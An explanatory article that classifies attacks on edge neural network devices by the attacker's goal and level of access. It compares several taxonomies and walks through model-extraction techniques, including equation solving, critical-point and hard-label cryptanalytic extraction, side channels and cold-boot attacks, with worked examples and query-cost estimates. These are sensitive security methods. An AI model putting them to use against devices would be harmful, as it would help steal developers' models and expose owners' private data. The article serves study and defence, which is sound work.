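# Attacks on edge neural networks, classified by the attacker's goal and level of access

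## What is an edge neural network, and what is there to attack?

An edge neural network runs on the device where its data originate, such as a camera, car, phone or factory sensor, rather than in a data centre. The device normally does only inference, which is applying a trained network to new inputs. The network is trained beforehand, usually on a large server, and the developer then compresses it to fit the device, as *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) describes. Current uses range from pedestrian detection in vehicles to language models inside a web browser.

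These devices handle private data and contain networks that are expensive to develop, and people act on the networks' outputs. *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues, 2019) proposed classifying attacks on these networks by the attacker's goal and level of access. To use that classification, one has to know which parts a device has and what each part holds.

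### What a network consists of

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers a and computes g(Wa + b). Training sets the weights W and the biases b. The function g is simple and non-linear, most often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer's outputs, called activations, are the next layer's input. Networks for images consist largely of convolutional layers, which slide a small window of weights (3×3, for example) across the image and reuse the same weights at every position. A network's architecture is the number of layers, their types and sizes, and how they connect.

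Nearly all of a neural network's computation is multiplication and addition. ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, has 25.5 million weights and needs 3.9 billion multiply-accumulate operations to classify one image, according to *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (Sze, Chen and colleagues, 2017).

General-purpose processors use 32-bit floating-point numbers by default. Quantisation rounds each number to one of a smaller set of levels, and 8 bits give 256 of them. A scale factor sets the values that the levels represent, so the same 8 bits can cover −128 to 127 in steps of 1, or −0.125 to about 0.124 in steps of about 0.001. Networks lose little accuracy as a result. In the results that Sze and colleagues collected, the older classifier AlexNet lost 0.6 percentage points of accuracy with 8-bit weights and activations, while an 8-bit multiplication took 18.5 times less energy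 than a 32-bit floating-point one. The scheme in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (2017) still uses 32 bits for biases. Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator, runs only fully 8-bit models, according to *TensorFlow models on the Edge TPU* from Coral, Google's product line for such chips. When weights are 8-bit, an attacker has only 256 possible values to consider for each one.

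### One picture through a smart camera

A doorbell camera, for example, might have a general-purpose host processor and a separate accelerator, the chip that does the network's arithmetic quickly and with little power.

The sensor delivers a raw frame. An image signal processor turns it into a colour picture, then crops and scales it to the dimensions the network expects. Raspberry Pi's *AI Camera*, the documentation of a camera for small computers, calls the result the input tensor. At this stage the device holds the user's input in its most readable form, a picture of whoever stands at the door. This is also the only stage where a stranger with no tools can feed something in, by holding it up to the lens.

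The host processor runs the operating system and the camera's software. At start-up it reads the model from flash into DRAM, the large main memory, which is usually a separate chip and loses its contents after the power goes off. Flash keeps its contents without power, so it holds the complete architecture and weights even while the camera is off. *DeepFreeze* (Won, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) examined a Raspberry Pi host with an Intel Neural Compute Stick 2 as its accelerator. In that setup, the model consists of two files, one listing the layers and the other containing the weights in order. The developer can encrypt both, but the host must decrypt them before passing the network to the accelerator, so a readable copy lies in the host's memory while the device works. An attacker with full administrative control of the host can also potentially take the data it sends to the accelerator,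 without attacking the accelerator itself (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024, *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*).

The accelerator has its own memory, SRAM on the same chip as the arithmetic units, which is fast but small. One DRAM access uses about a hundred times as much energy as a multiply-accumulate, according to *Hardware and Software Optimizations for Accelerating Deep Neural Networks* (2020), so designers keep whatever they can on the chip, but often not everything fits. The Edge TPU has roughly 8 MB of SRAM. According to Coral's *Edge TPU Compiler*, the chip fetches any layer that does not fit from external memory at run time. ResNet-50 at 8 bits per weight takes up about 25 MB, so more than two thirds of it would have to cross the wires between the chips. Google's *Coral NPU datasheet* lists just 32 KB of on-chip data memory for the newer Coral NPU.

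Large activations may travel the same wires. They are sensitive because they derive from the user's picture and because an attacker can use them to infer the weights, as Isakov and colleagues note. Even if everything is encrypted, an attacker can still see the timing and addresses of the traffic, which depend on the network's architecture.

Finally, the accelerator returns a score for each class. The host picks the class with the highest score, such as "person", and sends an alert. The result can be sensitive, as with a medical diagnosis. For a doorbell, it matters more that the result is correct (integrity) and that it arrives (availability).

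Some cameras, including the Raspberry Pi camera, put the accelerator inside the image sensor, which removes one of these crossings. But according to Raspberry Pi, the camera sends the frame to the host along with the network's output, so the picture still crosses the board. The host also sends the model to the camera by wire, and an announcement on element14 Community mentions a 16 MB flash chip, outside the sensor on the camera board, that keeps recently used models.

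Researchers have studied some of these assets more than others. Tsiatsikas and colleagues examined 71 papers from 2019 to 2025 and found that about a quarter of the attack papers and half of the defence papers concern model theft. About a third of the attack papers concern adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make the network err, but none of the defence papers addresses them. Part of that gap may come from how the papers were selected, since researchers who work on making networks robust often don't mention the device the networks run on.

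### Why the network is there, and who holds it

A hospital may be unwilling, or legally unable, to send patients' data to someone else's server. A drone cannot wait for a data centre to reply. Sending data also uses energy, but sometimes it saves power to send part of the work: Isakov and colleagues cite a case where a device used the least power by running the first few convolutional layers itself and leaving the rest to the cloud. Some sensors produce more data than anyone can store or send. Their extreme example is the Large Hadron Collider, which produces hundreds of terabytes per second or more.

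Accelerators made local inference practical. Coral's *Edge TPU performance benchmarks* lists ResNet-50 at 1,763 milliseconds on an embedded processor alone and 56 milliseconds with an Edge TPU. Coral's *Accelerator Module datasheet* (2020) lists MobileNet v2, a much lighter network, at 2.4 milliseconds and 1.4 watts.

Tsiatsikas and colleagues count local inference as a security gain because it narrows the attack surface to the device itself. That is fair for the user's data, which stays with the customer instead of going to a cloud service. But it is close to the opposite for the model's developer, who would keep the model in a cloud service but hands it to the customer in an edge product. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026) contrasts servers in hardened facilities with devices in factories and public spaces, where people can tamper with them or take them apart. The customer has the best access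 of all, since he bought the device and doesn't need to break in anywhere.

Won and colleagues assume, roughly, an attacker who has the device in his hands and wants a copy of its model that he can run elsewhere without paying licence fees. He can take his time and buy a second device to practise on. Copying the model saves him the expense of developing one. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) mentions a model with 340 million parameters that took hardware costing 61,000 dollars for a single training run, and collecting the data and finding a good design add to that. If the attacker is instead a burglar, an installer or somebody on the same network, the victim can be the device's owner, and then the pictures are usually worth more than the model.

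### How an accelerator differs from a chip that guards a key

Engineers learned much of what they know about physical attacks from general-purpose processors and chips that handle cryptographic keys. Lee and colleagues describe how attacking an accelerator differs, and most of the differences make the attack harder.

Most accelerators use data-independent execution, which means they perform the same operations in the same time whatever the input values are. A picture of an empty doorstep and a picture of a crowd cause the same multiplications in the same order. Designers rely on this to plan every transfer between memories before the first picture arrives. On a chip whose running time varies with the data, an attacker can learn about the data by timing the chip. On most accelerators, timing reveals only coarse facts, such as the number of cycles a whole layer takes. Those facts still describe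 the network's architecture, and they repeat with every picture, so data-independent execution protects inputs and weights better than it protects the architecture.

The arithmetic also happens in many places at once. Eyeriss, a research accelerator, has a 14-by-12 grid of processing elements. Anyone who measures its power consumption gets the total for up to 168 simultaneous calculations, each with its own input and weight.

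An attacker also has far more data to steal from a neural network than from a cryptographic chip. A cryptographic key has 128 or 256 bits, while the weights of ResNet-50, at 8 bits each, total about 204 million bits. An attacker who needs minutes of measurement for each weight cannot practically steal the whole network, even if the method works perfectly on one weight. Attackers must also find out what they are measuring. Cryptographic chips usually run a published standard, so an attacker can calculate what the chip should be doing, but there is no standard neural network.

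Random bit flips in a neural network often do little, whereas a single flipped bit in a cryptographic key spoils everything that depends on the key. An attacker who wants to damage a network therefore has to choose which bits to flip. The same tolerance of errors helps an attacker who wants to steal the network, because an imperfect copy can still work well. The copies that Won and colleagues recovered had an error rate of 0.04% in the weights and lost at most 0.5% of accuracy.

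Lee and colleagues conclude that fully recovering a network's fine detail is hard in practice, and that many attacks therefore try to recover only the architecture or the class of the user's input. That seems right for accelerators whose weights stay inside the chip, but it does not apply to the doorbell camera above, where the complete model is also stored in flash and in the host's memory.

### Where execution does depend on the data

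Data-independence is a property of a particular network on particular hardware, and there are several ways to lose it.

- Skipping zeros: ReLU turns many activations into zeros, between 19% and 63% of them in the layers of AlexNet, and multiplying by zero is wasted effort. In the designs that Sze and colleagues review, one accelerator leaves out the memory read and the multiplication and saves 45% of the energy. Another skips the clock cycle too and runs 1.37 times as fast. In the first design the time stays fixed and only the power varies with the data. In the second the running time varies as well.
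- Early exits: some networks can give an answer after a few layers if the input is easy, so a hard picture takes longer. Cascades do the same with whole networks. Isakov and colleagues describe a research programme for sensors that sleep for years, in which a small network wakes a larger one when it detects a certain pattern.
- Inputs of variable length: a recurrent network handles a sentence or a recording piece by piece, and a longer input takes more steps. Language models that write their answer a piece at a time behave similarly, which makes the general claim of data-independence weaker now than it was in 2019.

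Timing also depends on the hardware. On some microcontrollers, the time a floating-point operation or a ReLU takes varies with the values it processes, whereas a dedicated circuit finishes both in a fixed number of cycles. Even when the operations and their timing don't depend on the data, the power a circuit draws still does.

### What counts as stealing a model

A black-box attacker knows nothing about the network's internals, while a white-box attacker knows them fully, including the weights. Many real attackers have partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. Adversarial examples are much easier to find with the weights, and an attacker who must choose which bits to flip usually needs the weights to choose well. Model extraction means obtaining the architecture, the weights or a copy that behaves like the original. It is a form of theft, but it also prepares for other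 attacks by giving a black-box attacker something close to white-box access.

Jagielski and colleagues grade extraction by its result. Here, O is the original network, C is the copy, and top(·) is the class with the highest score.

- Exact extraction yields the same architecture and the same weights.
- Functionally equivalent extraction yields the same output for every possible input: C(x) = O(x) for all x.
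- High-fidelity extraction makes the copy agree with the original as often as possible on a chosen kind of input. In their experiments this means maximising the probability that top(C(x)) = top(O(x)).
- Task-accurate extraction maximises the probability that top(C(x)) = y, where y is the correct answer.

A copy's fidelity (how often it agrees with the original) can differ from its accuracy (how often it is right) when the original makes mistakes. If the original gets 90 of 100 test pictures right, a copy that repeats all its answers, including the errors, has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy. A copy that gets 95 right is more accurate, but it must disagree with the original on at least 5 pictures. An attacker who wants to avoid licence fees will prefer the more accurate copy, while one who is preparing adversarial examples needs the copy with higher fidelity, because more of the inputs that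 fool it will also fool the original.

Many networks cannot be extracted exactly from their inputs and outputs alone. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, as does reordering the neurons in a layer, so no number of queries can distinguish these versions of the network. *SNIFF* (2020), a study of fault attacks, limits this result to black-box attackers who cause no faults, a condition that matters for edge devices.

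Functional equivalence can also be infeasible. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some two-layer networks of width 3k take on the order of p^k queries to extract, where p is the number of values that one input can take. With 8-bit pixels and k = 10, a width of only 30 neurons, that is 2^80, or about 10^24 queries. Such a network can output zero almost everywhere, and the attacker has to find the tiny region where it does not. The theorem rules out a method that is efficient for all networks, but a network like this has no practical use, so the theorem is little evidence that any one product is safe. Training a copy achieves less than functional equivalence. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the best replica reached 93.4% fidelity, although the attacker had all the training data and settings. Neither limit applies to an attacker who can measure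 the device itself. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge this about their own theorem and cite a functionally equivalent extraction that used the power consumption of a microprocessor.

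## How does the scheme sort attacks?

Isakov and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker agenda, which is what the attacker wants to achieve, and the level of access, which is the parts of the device the attacker can observe or touch. These form a grid with agendas as rows and levels of access as columns. Copying a network by sending it thousands of pictures is in the same row as copying it by reading a memory chip, but in a different column.

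### What the attacker wants

The scheme has four basic goals:

- Denial of service means preventing the device from doing its job. An intruder may want a smart camera to stop classifying what it records, so that it raises no alarm.
- A user privacy violation gives the attacker data that the device has measured or stored. The authors' example is a voice assistant from which he retrieves earlier commands.
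- A model privacy violation gives him the network. He may want to sell it or use it in a product of his own, find adversarial examples more easily, or learn about the data on which the developer trained it.
- An integrity violation leaves the device running but makes the network perform in an unacceptable way. Malware might shape its network packets so that an intrusion detection system built on a neural network lets them pass.

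All four concern a single device. Isakov and colleagues add two rows for "general" violations, one of user privacy and one of integrity. These affect several devices, including some that the attacker doesn't physically control. Their example is federated learning, where many devices train one network together. An attacker who controls one device can plant a backdoor (a hidden response to some trigger) in all the others.

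The scheme has no general row for model privacy, and one would add little. If every camera in a product line holds the same network, an attacker who copies it from one camera has the network used in all of them. The scheme also has no general row for denial of service, but the reason is less obvious, since an attacker who corrupts a shared network could make it useless on every device that runs it.

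Isakov and colleagues order the rows by severity, from denial of service on one device up to full access to a network of devices. They don't argue for this order, and it is best read as a rough default because the middle of the ranking depends on the product. An hour without service is a nuisance for a doorbell, but for a drone in flight it may be worse than the theft of the model. The authors name drones and self-driving cars as applications with hard availability guarantees.

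### What the attacker can reach

The columns run from the least to the most invasive access:

- With API access, the attacker uses only the device's conventional channels. These are its network connection, as with a machine translation system, or its sensors, as with a voice assistant.
- With a software side channel, he also measures side effects of the computation without touching the device, such as how long a reply takes or how much traffic the device sends to the cloud. Cache attacks belong here too. They show which memory addresses a processor has used recently.
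- With a physical side channel, he is close to the device and measures its power use or electromagnetic emission. He doesn't need access to the circuit board.
- With board probing, he can read any exposed wire on the circuit board, drive signals onto it, and get at the memory chips. He cannot get inside a chip, and he leaves no evidence of tampering.
- With invasive access, he reaches the inside of a chip. He may remove its package (decapsulation), place probes on its internal wires (microprobing), use chemicals to reveal what a read-only memory contains, or read RAM with a scanning electron microscope.

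Another column lists attacks during training. Isakov and colleagues include it for completeness, but their survey excludes attacks that happen strictly before deployment. Devices that keep learning while people use them, such as phones with predictive keyboards, remain in scope.

More invasive attacks tend to cost more. An attacker can usually automate API and software side-channel attacks and run them remotely. Invasive attacks typically need a specialised laboratory and often destroy the device, so the attacker may have to buy several before succeeding.

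Each level of access usually includes the levels before it. For example, an attacker who can open a chip can also probe the board around it. Cache attacks are an exception because they require the attacker to run a program on the victim's processor. An attacker who holds a measuring coil next to a locked camera has more invasive access than a malicious app does, but can't carry out a cache attack because he can't run a program on the camera.

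The axis also leaves out what the attacker knows. An attacker might steal the weights to work out which bits to flip or to find adversarial examples. This attack violates model privacy first and then integrity, perhaps with a different kind of access each time. It falls into two cells, and the grid cannot show their order.

### The grid

The table below reconstructs the grid from the text of the 2019 paper, so a few entries may differ from the paper's figure. "Expected" marks attacks that the paper describes or predicts without citing a published case. A dash means the paper names no attack.

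| Goal | API | Software side channel | Physical side channel | Board probing | Invasive | During training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Expected: inputs that slow down data-dependent networks | – | – | Expected: fake memory accesses on a bus | – | – |
| User privacy, one device | – | – (looked for, none found) | Recovering the input picture from power use | Expected: reading activations from memory | Expected: microprobing past the decryption of user data | – |
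| Model privacy | Training a copy on the device's answers | Inferring layer sizes from cache use | Recovering weights from power use | Expected: recording the weights on the memory bus | Expected: cold-boot attack | – |
| Integrity, one device | Adversarial examples | – | Rowhammer bit flips | Expected: overwriting memory | Laser faults | Trojans in the network before deployment (out of scope) |
| User privacy, several devices | Membership inference | – | – | – | – | – |
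| Integrity, several devices | – | – | – | – | – | Backdoor through federated learning |

Seventeen of the 36 cells have an entry, and seven of those entries are expectations. These seven include all four entries for board probing, although the paper describes recording the model from the memory bus as a simple attack.

A dash can mean that nobody had tried an attack or that the attack makes no sense. Measuring a camera's power use cannot stop the camera, so the cell for denial of service through a physical side channel will stay empty. By the same logic, the integrity cell next to it should be empty too. Rowhammer reads rows of DRAM repeatedly until bits in neighbouring rows flip. It changes data instead of observing them, and the attacker can do it in software. Isakov and colleagues nevertheless discuss such faults in their passage on physical side channels, and they return to the choice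 of which bits to flip under invasive attacks.

Some other entries could also stand elsewhere:

- Membership inference means finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. The authors mention learning about training data as one motive for stealing a model, which points to the model privacy row. The table has it under user privacy for several devices because the people in the training data are mostly not the owner of the device under attack. With a predictive keyboard that has memorised passwords, they are other users.
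- A cold-boot attack relies on the fact that DRAM keeps its contents for a short time after the power goes off, and longer when it is cold. The paper lists it under both board probing and invasive attacks, while Isakov and colleagues list it only as invasive in the slides of their talk. Chilling a memory chip and reading it does not open any package, so board probing fits the definitions better.
- Differential power analysis compares many power measurements with the values predicted for each guess at a weight. The authors note that it may require decapsulation, and that it would then count as invasive. The same calculation can therefore fall in two columns, depending on how good a signal the attacker gets from outside the chip.

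### Claims that experiments can check

Isakov and colleagues claim that denial of service applies only to accelerators running data-dependent models, such as recurrent networks and networks with early exits. No input should be able to slow down a feedforward network, in which data pass once from the first layer to the last. In their slides, they write that "Denial of Service does not work on DNNs & CNNs" (deep and convolutional neural networks), but they also call such attacks under-explored, which is a reason to treat the claim with caution.

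The argument covers only attacks that work through inputs. The paper defines denial of service much more broadly, as keeping the device from completing its function. In its discussion of board probing, it also warns that fake accesses on a bus can deny service even when memory is encrypted. That attack would work against any network, so the claim only makes sense for the API column.

None of the attacks in the review used a software side channel to obtain a user's inputs or a network's weights, either. All the software side-channel attacks it covers tried to recover the architecture. One of them, Cache Telepathy, measures the sizes of matrix multiplications to narrow down the possible architectures. According to the review, inputs and weights were not recovered this way because timing reveals how much computation a task takes and a cache reveals which addresses a program used, but neither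 typically reveals the data. This explanation depends on the program's timing and memory accesses being the same whatever the data values are. The review identifies sensors in which a small network wakes a larger one as inherently vulnerable to timing attacks, because making every run equally long would undo the savings that justify the design.

They also predicted that software side channels might be less useful at the edge than in the cloud, because attackers normally use them to break the separation between users of one machine, and an edge device typically has one user. But they expected devices that run several networks with different privileges to become common, which would weaken this prediction.

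Finally, as of 2019 they had found no cold-boot or microprobing attack on a neural network accelerator, though they expected accelerators to be vulnerable to both. Lee and colleagues have since reported a cold-boot attack on a commercial edge accelerator, so they were right about cold-boot attacks, although this one read the host processor's memory and not the accelerator's own.

In their passage on defences, Isakov and colleagues write that power and timing attacks should not reveal anything about a network as long as its behaviour is data-independent. This is too strong, because their own survey describes how an attacker recovers weights by differential power analysis. The claim is reasonable if it means only that timing won't reveal inputs or weights.

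### One attack in four schemes

Other researchers classify attacks differently. An attack that Hua, Zhang and Suh published in 2018 is useful for comparing the schemes, because each scheme groups it with different attacks. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes how it works.

The target is a convolutional network on an accelerator that encrypts everything it keeps in external memory. The attacker cannot read the data but sees the address and time of every memory access and whether it is a read or a write. When the accelerator writes a block and then reads it back, one layer has ended and the next has begun. A block that it only reads contains weights. The sizes of the blocks restrict the possible shapes of each layer, and the time each layer takes rules out more. For AlexNet, this left 24 candidate architectures. If the accelerator also doesn't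 store zeros, the attacker can adjust the inputs until an output changes from zero to non-zero, and use that to work out the ratio of each weight to its bias.

In the 2019 scheme, the attack clearly belongs in the row for attackers who want the model. Its column is less clear, but by the scheme's definitions it is board probing. Isakov and colleagues discuss the attack under physical side channels, yet their definition of board probing includes timing information from any exposed bus, and their passage on board probing describes the same leak. The slides treat both categories as non-invasive physical attacks, so the choice doesn't arise there.

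Lee and colleagues first sort attacks by which parts of the hardware a designer can trust. In off-chip attacks, the memory and wires outside the accelerator are exposed, but the attacker cannot observe or disturb the accelerator itself. In on-chip attacks, the attacker gets information directly from the accelerator or interferes with it. In the third category, hardware trojans, someone has altered the circuit during design or manufacture. Lee and colleagues then divide the attacks within these categories into those on confidentiality, integrity and availability.

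Hua's attack is an off-chip attack on confidentiality, in the same class as a cold-boot attack. Measuring the same accelerator's power use is an on-chip attack, in the same class as microprobing. Lee and colleagues therefore group a coil held near a chip with a needle inside it, which the 2019 scheme places two columns apart. But their boundary helps designers see what a defense covers. For example, encrypting all data that leave the chip protects their contents against every off-chip reader, but not against power measurements. The boundary can move if the manufacturer stacks the memory in the same package as the processor. The attacker can then no longer probe the bus between them, and some designers treat that memory as trusted.

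Hardware trojans have no cell in the 2019 grid, because its training column covers altered networks but not altered circuits. A trojan typically stays inactive until a rare event triggers it, which helps it pass ordinary tests, and then leaks data, corrupts results or drains the battery. Lee and colleagues also note that attackers can take some power measurements remotely, through a software interface meant for power monitoring. Their scheme still classes this as an on-chip attack. The 2019 scheme requires physical proximity for power analysis, so it is unclear which column such an attack belongs in.

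Mohammadi and colleagues cover only side channels but sort them more finely. They classify each attack by the source of the leak (cache, memory, timing, power, electromagnetic emission, or a graphics processor's switching between programs), the type of hardware, and the attacker's target (the architecture, parameters or inputs). They also record whether the attacker has physical or remote access and whether he only observes or also interferes. Hua's attack, for example, exploits a memory leak on a custom accelerator to recover the architecture and parameters.

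Separating those two objectives improves on the 2019 scheme, which has one row for both. The attack recovers the architecture wherever the attacker can see the memory traffic, but it recovers information about the weights only if the accelerator skips zeros. A designer can therefore prevent the leak about the weights, but not the recovery of the architecture, by no longer skipping zeros. The label "model privacy" is too coarse to show that difference. Mohammadi and colleagues make fewer distinctions about access. They classify a coil near the camera, a probe on its board and a needle in its chip all as physical. Their scheme excludes adversarial examples because these don't rely on a leak.

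*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a taxonomy for machine learning in general. It separates predictive from generative systems, then sorts attacks by the stage of learning and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive systems, the attacker's goal is to compromise availability, integrity or privacy, with privacy including the secrecy of the model. Five of the six capabilities are control over training data, test data, the model and the source code, and the ability to send queries. The sixth is a restriction on labels, under which the attacker can insert training examples but cannot choose their labels.

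These capabilities don't include access to hardware. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform that runs a system to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. They mention side channels and Rowhammer as techniques for model extraction, which they otherwise define by queries to a model in the cloud. The scheme therefore puts Hua's attack in the same class as attacks by people who have never seen the device: privacy compromise by model extraction at the deployment stage.

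The NIST taxonomy also classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge, which the 2019 scheme does not. Between white-box and black-box attacks, Vassilev and colleagues include a grey-box category for partial knowledge. Hua's attacker starts without the architecture or the weights, but learns enough of the architecture from memory traffic for a grey-box attack. The taxonomy's list of availability attacks also differs from the 2019 grid. It includes energy-latency attacks, which need only black-box access to the model. Researchers have developed these for many vision and language tasks. The list also includes model poisoning in federated learning, a type of denial of service across several devices that has no row in Isakov and colleagues' grid.

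Query access covers most of what an outside attacker can do to a network that is reachable only over the internet. With a doorbell camera, that category would include both a passer-by with a printed picture and an owner with probes on the circuit board. The 2019 scheme separates these two attackers, who call for different defences.

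## What can an attacker do through inputs and outputs alone?

What an attacker with API access can achieve depends mostly on how precisely he controls the input and how much of the output he sees. Somebody who holds pictures up to a doorbell camera has little control over the input, because the lens, cropping and scaling change what he shows, and he may learn only whether an alert went off. A customer whose phone app accepts any file and displays a score for every class is much closer to the ideal case that most researchers assume.

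### Solving for the weights of a simple model

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) treats extraction as solving equations. The method suits logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds a bias and turns the sum into a probability: p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)). The attacker can turn the probability back into the sum, because ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b. Each returned probability therefore gives one linear equation in the weights and bias. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to recover them.

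For a model with two inputs, the attacker first sends (0, 0) and gets 0.269, which converts to −1, so b = −1. Sending (1, 0) returns 0.731, which converts to 1, so the first weight is 2. Sending (0, 1) returns 0.182, which converts to −1.5, so the second weight is −0.5. The same procedure takes 785 queries for a model whose input is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels.

Tramèr and colleagues also attacked two online services, BigML and Amazon, and designed a separate method for decision trees. Neural networks are harder to copy because their equations are not linear, so the attacker has to search for weights that fit the outputs. *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017) cites an average of 54,100 queries for a perfect copy of a network with just 20 hidden neurons.

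### Training a copy

For larger networks, the attacker usually gives up on recovering the weights and trains a "student" network of his own. He collects pictures of the kind the device normally processes and uses the device's outputs as training labels, so he doesn't need to know the correct answers.

An attacker who has no pictures can still copy a network by training another one to generate the queries. Copies made this way have reached 0.99 times the original's accuracy on photographs of house numbers with 2 million queries, and 0.92 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 20 million.

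A student model that gives the same answers as the original can still have quite different weights, as Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) note of their own reconstructions in *Extraction meets Distillation*. Such a student is therefore little help to an attacker who has to choose which bits to flip in the original's memory.

### Reading the weights from kinks in the output

A ReLU neuron outputs zero until its weighted sum turns positive, and then its output rises in a straight line. If an attacker moves the input of a ReLU network along a line, the output changes at a constant rate between the points where a neuron switches on or off. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) recovers the weights from these critical points.

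Suppose that one hidden neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) and the output layer multiplies the result by 3. The attacker knows none of these numbers. He measures the slope at both ends of a line, finds that it differs, and keeps halving the interval until he has located a critical point, say (1, 1). He then takes a small step of length h in a direction e, once forwards and once backwards, and computes

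[f(x + he) + f(x − he) − 2f(x)] / h.

Everything that changes at a constant rate cancels, including the contributions of the other neurons. Steps along x₁ give 6, which is 3 × 2. Steps along x₂ give 3, which is 3 × 1. Changing both inputs together gives 3. Weights of the same sign would have given 9, so the signs differ. The weights are therefore in the ratio 2 : −1. The neuron's sum is zero at (1, 1), so the bias on the same scale is −1.

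The attacker still doesn't know whether the neuron's weights are (2, −1) or (−2, 1), because both produce the same kink. Carlini and colleagues found the signs in deeper layers by trying combinations, the number of which doubles with every neuron. Once a layer is complete, the attacker can calculate its effect, remove it and start on the next layer.

Their largest target classified handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and had 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and one output, with 100,480 parameters in all. The attack took about 3 million queries (2^21.5) and less than an hour. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 4 parts in 100 million. The earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues needed 1.2 million queries on a network of this size, but its worst error was about 34, which makes the copy useless.

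Carlini and colleagues compare a network to a cipher and its weights to the key. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that resist attackers who can choose the inputs. Nobody designs neural networks with that aim, so it would be surprising if they resisted such attackers. This is a convincing argument that the weights can be recovered in principle, but it gives little indication of how much work an attack takes, which has grown quickly with network depth.

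In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2023) introduced a much faster way to determine the signs and reported that it worked on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, about 1.2 million parameters. But Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that the experiment assumed the weights were already known except for their signs, and that the existing method for finding those weights failed in practice beyond the third layer.

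Liu and colleagues traced the failure to two causes. In deep layers, the attacker often has too few independent equations, and he can mistake a neuron in a later layer for one in the layer he is working on. With their remedies, they recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers, though each layer had only eight neurons. The relative error was at most 0.00036 on 73% of the input space.

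### When the device gives only a label

Many products show only the winning class, not the scores, so the output is constant almost everywhere and has no slope to measure. The attacker instead looks for the decision boundary, where the label changes, for example from "shirt" to "coat". This boundary consists of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker uses these bends in place of the kinks.

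*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first such attack and reported that it took several hours on a single processor core for a network of 100,000 parameters. However, its running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) removed the exponential step in theory. But in its tests on trained networks, the step that finds the signs read the network's internal state, which an attacker limited to inputs and outputs cannot do.

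According to Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, a single neuron that is almost always active can stop a hard-label extraction attack, and observing that neuron switch between active and inactive becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. They propose recovering such a neuron from its effect on the next layer.

In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), Ito, Miura and Todo ran what they believe is the first complete labels-only attack on trained deep networks. Their new step determines a neuron's sign by comparing the decision boundary's direction on the two sides of each bend, because the neuron's weights contribute to that direction only on the side where it is active. In a separate test, the attacker was given everything except the signs of a network with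 five hidden layers of 128 neurons. Using 50 bends per neuron, the new method found the right sign for 506 of 510 neurons, while the older method found 337 from the same bends.

The complete attack targeted networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, which classified digits or pictures of clothing. Ito and colleagues recovered every neuron except those that were never or rarely active. The copies agreed with the originals on at least 98.4% of 100,000 random-noise inputs. This doesn't directly show how often they would agree on actual pictures.

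### Convolutional networks

Cameras mostly run convolutional networks, which often contain max pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. Pooling hides many critical points, because a neuron that switches on has no effect if its neighbour has a larger value. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling*, use the points where two neighbours tie for the largest value. At these points, pooling switches from one neighbour to the other, which also produces a kink.

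Researchers recovered all the parameters of a reduced LeNet-5, a small digit classifier from the 1990s, in about 210 million queries using the network's full output scores. On the standard modern version, they recovered the convolutional layers and 93% of the weights in the next layer. In *Model Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks with Max-Pooling*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2026) report accurate weight extraction on a compact network trained on CIFAR-10.

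These attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that the attacker doesn't need this knowledge for small convolutional networks. Each neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small window of the image, so most of its recovered weights are zero. The attacker can use the positions of the nonzero weights to work out the window's size and how far it moves at each step. The attack recovered the architecture of every network tested, with no queries beyond those used to recover the weights.

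### How much of this reaches a real device?

The table converts the query counts into time for a device that answers 30 image queries a second. All the sizes except the first are approximate.

| Attack | Output | Network | Parameters | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Full score | 1 hidden layer of 128 | 100,480 | 3 million | 27 hours |
| Chen and colleagues | Full scores | Reduced LeNet-5 | 11,000 | 210 million | 81 days |
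| Ito and colleagues | Label | 4 hidden layers of 16 | 14,000 | 5.3 billion | 5.6 years |
| Ito and colleagues | Label | 6 hidden layers of 16 | 14,000 | 106 billion | 112 years |

An attacker can shorten these times by buying more devices with the same network. A hundred devices would cut 112 years to a little over one.

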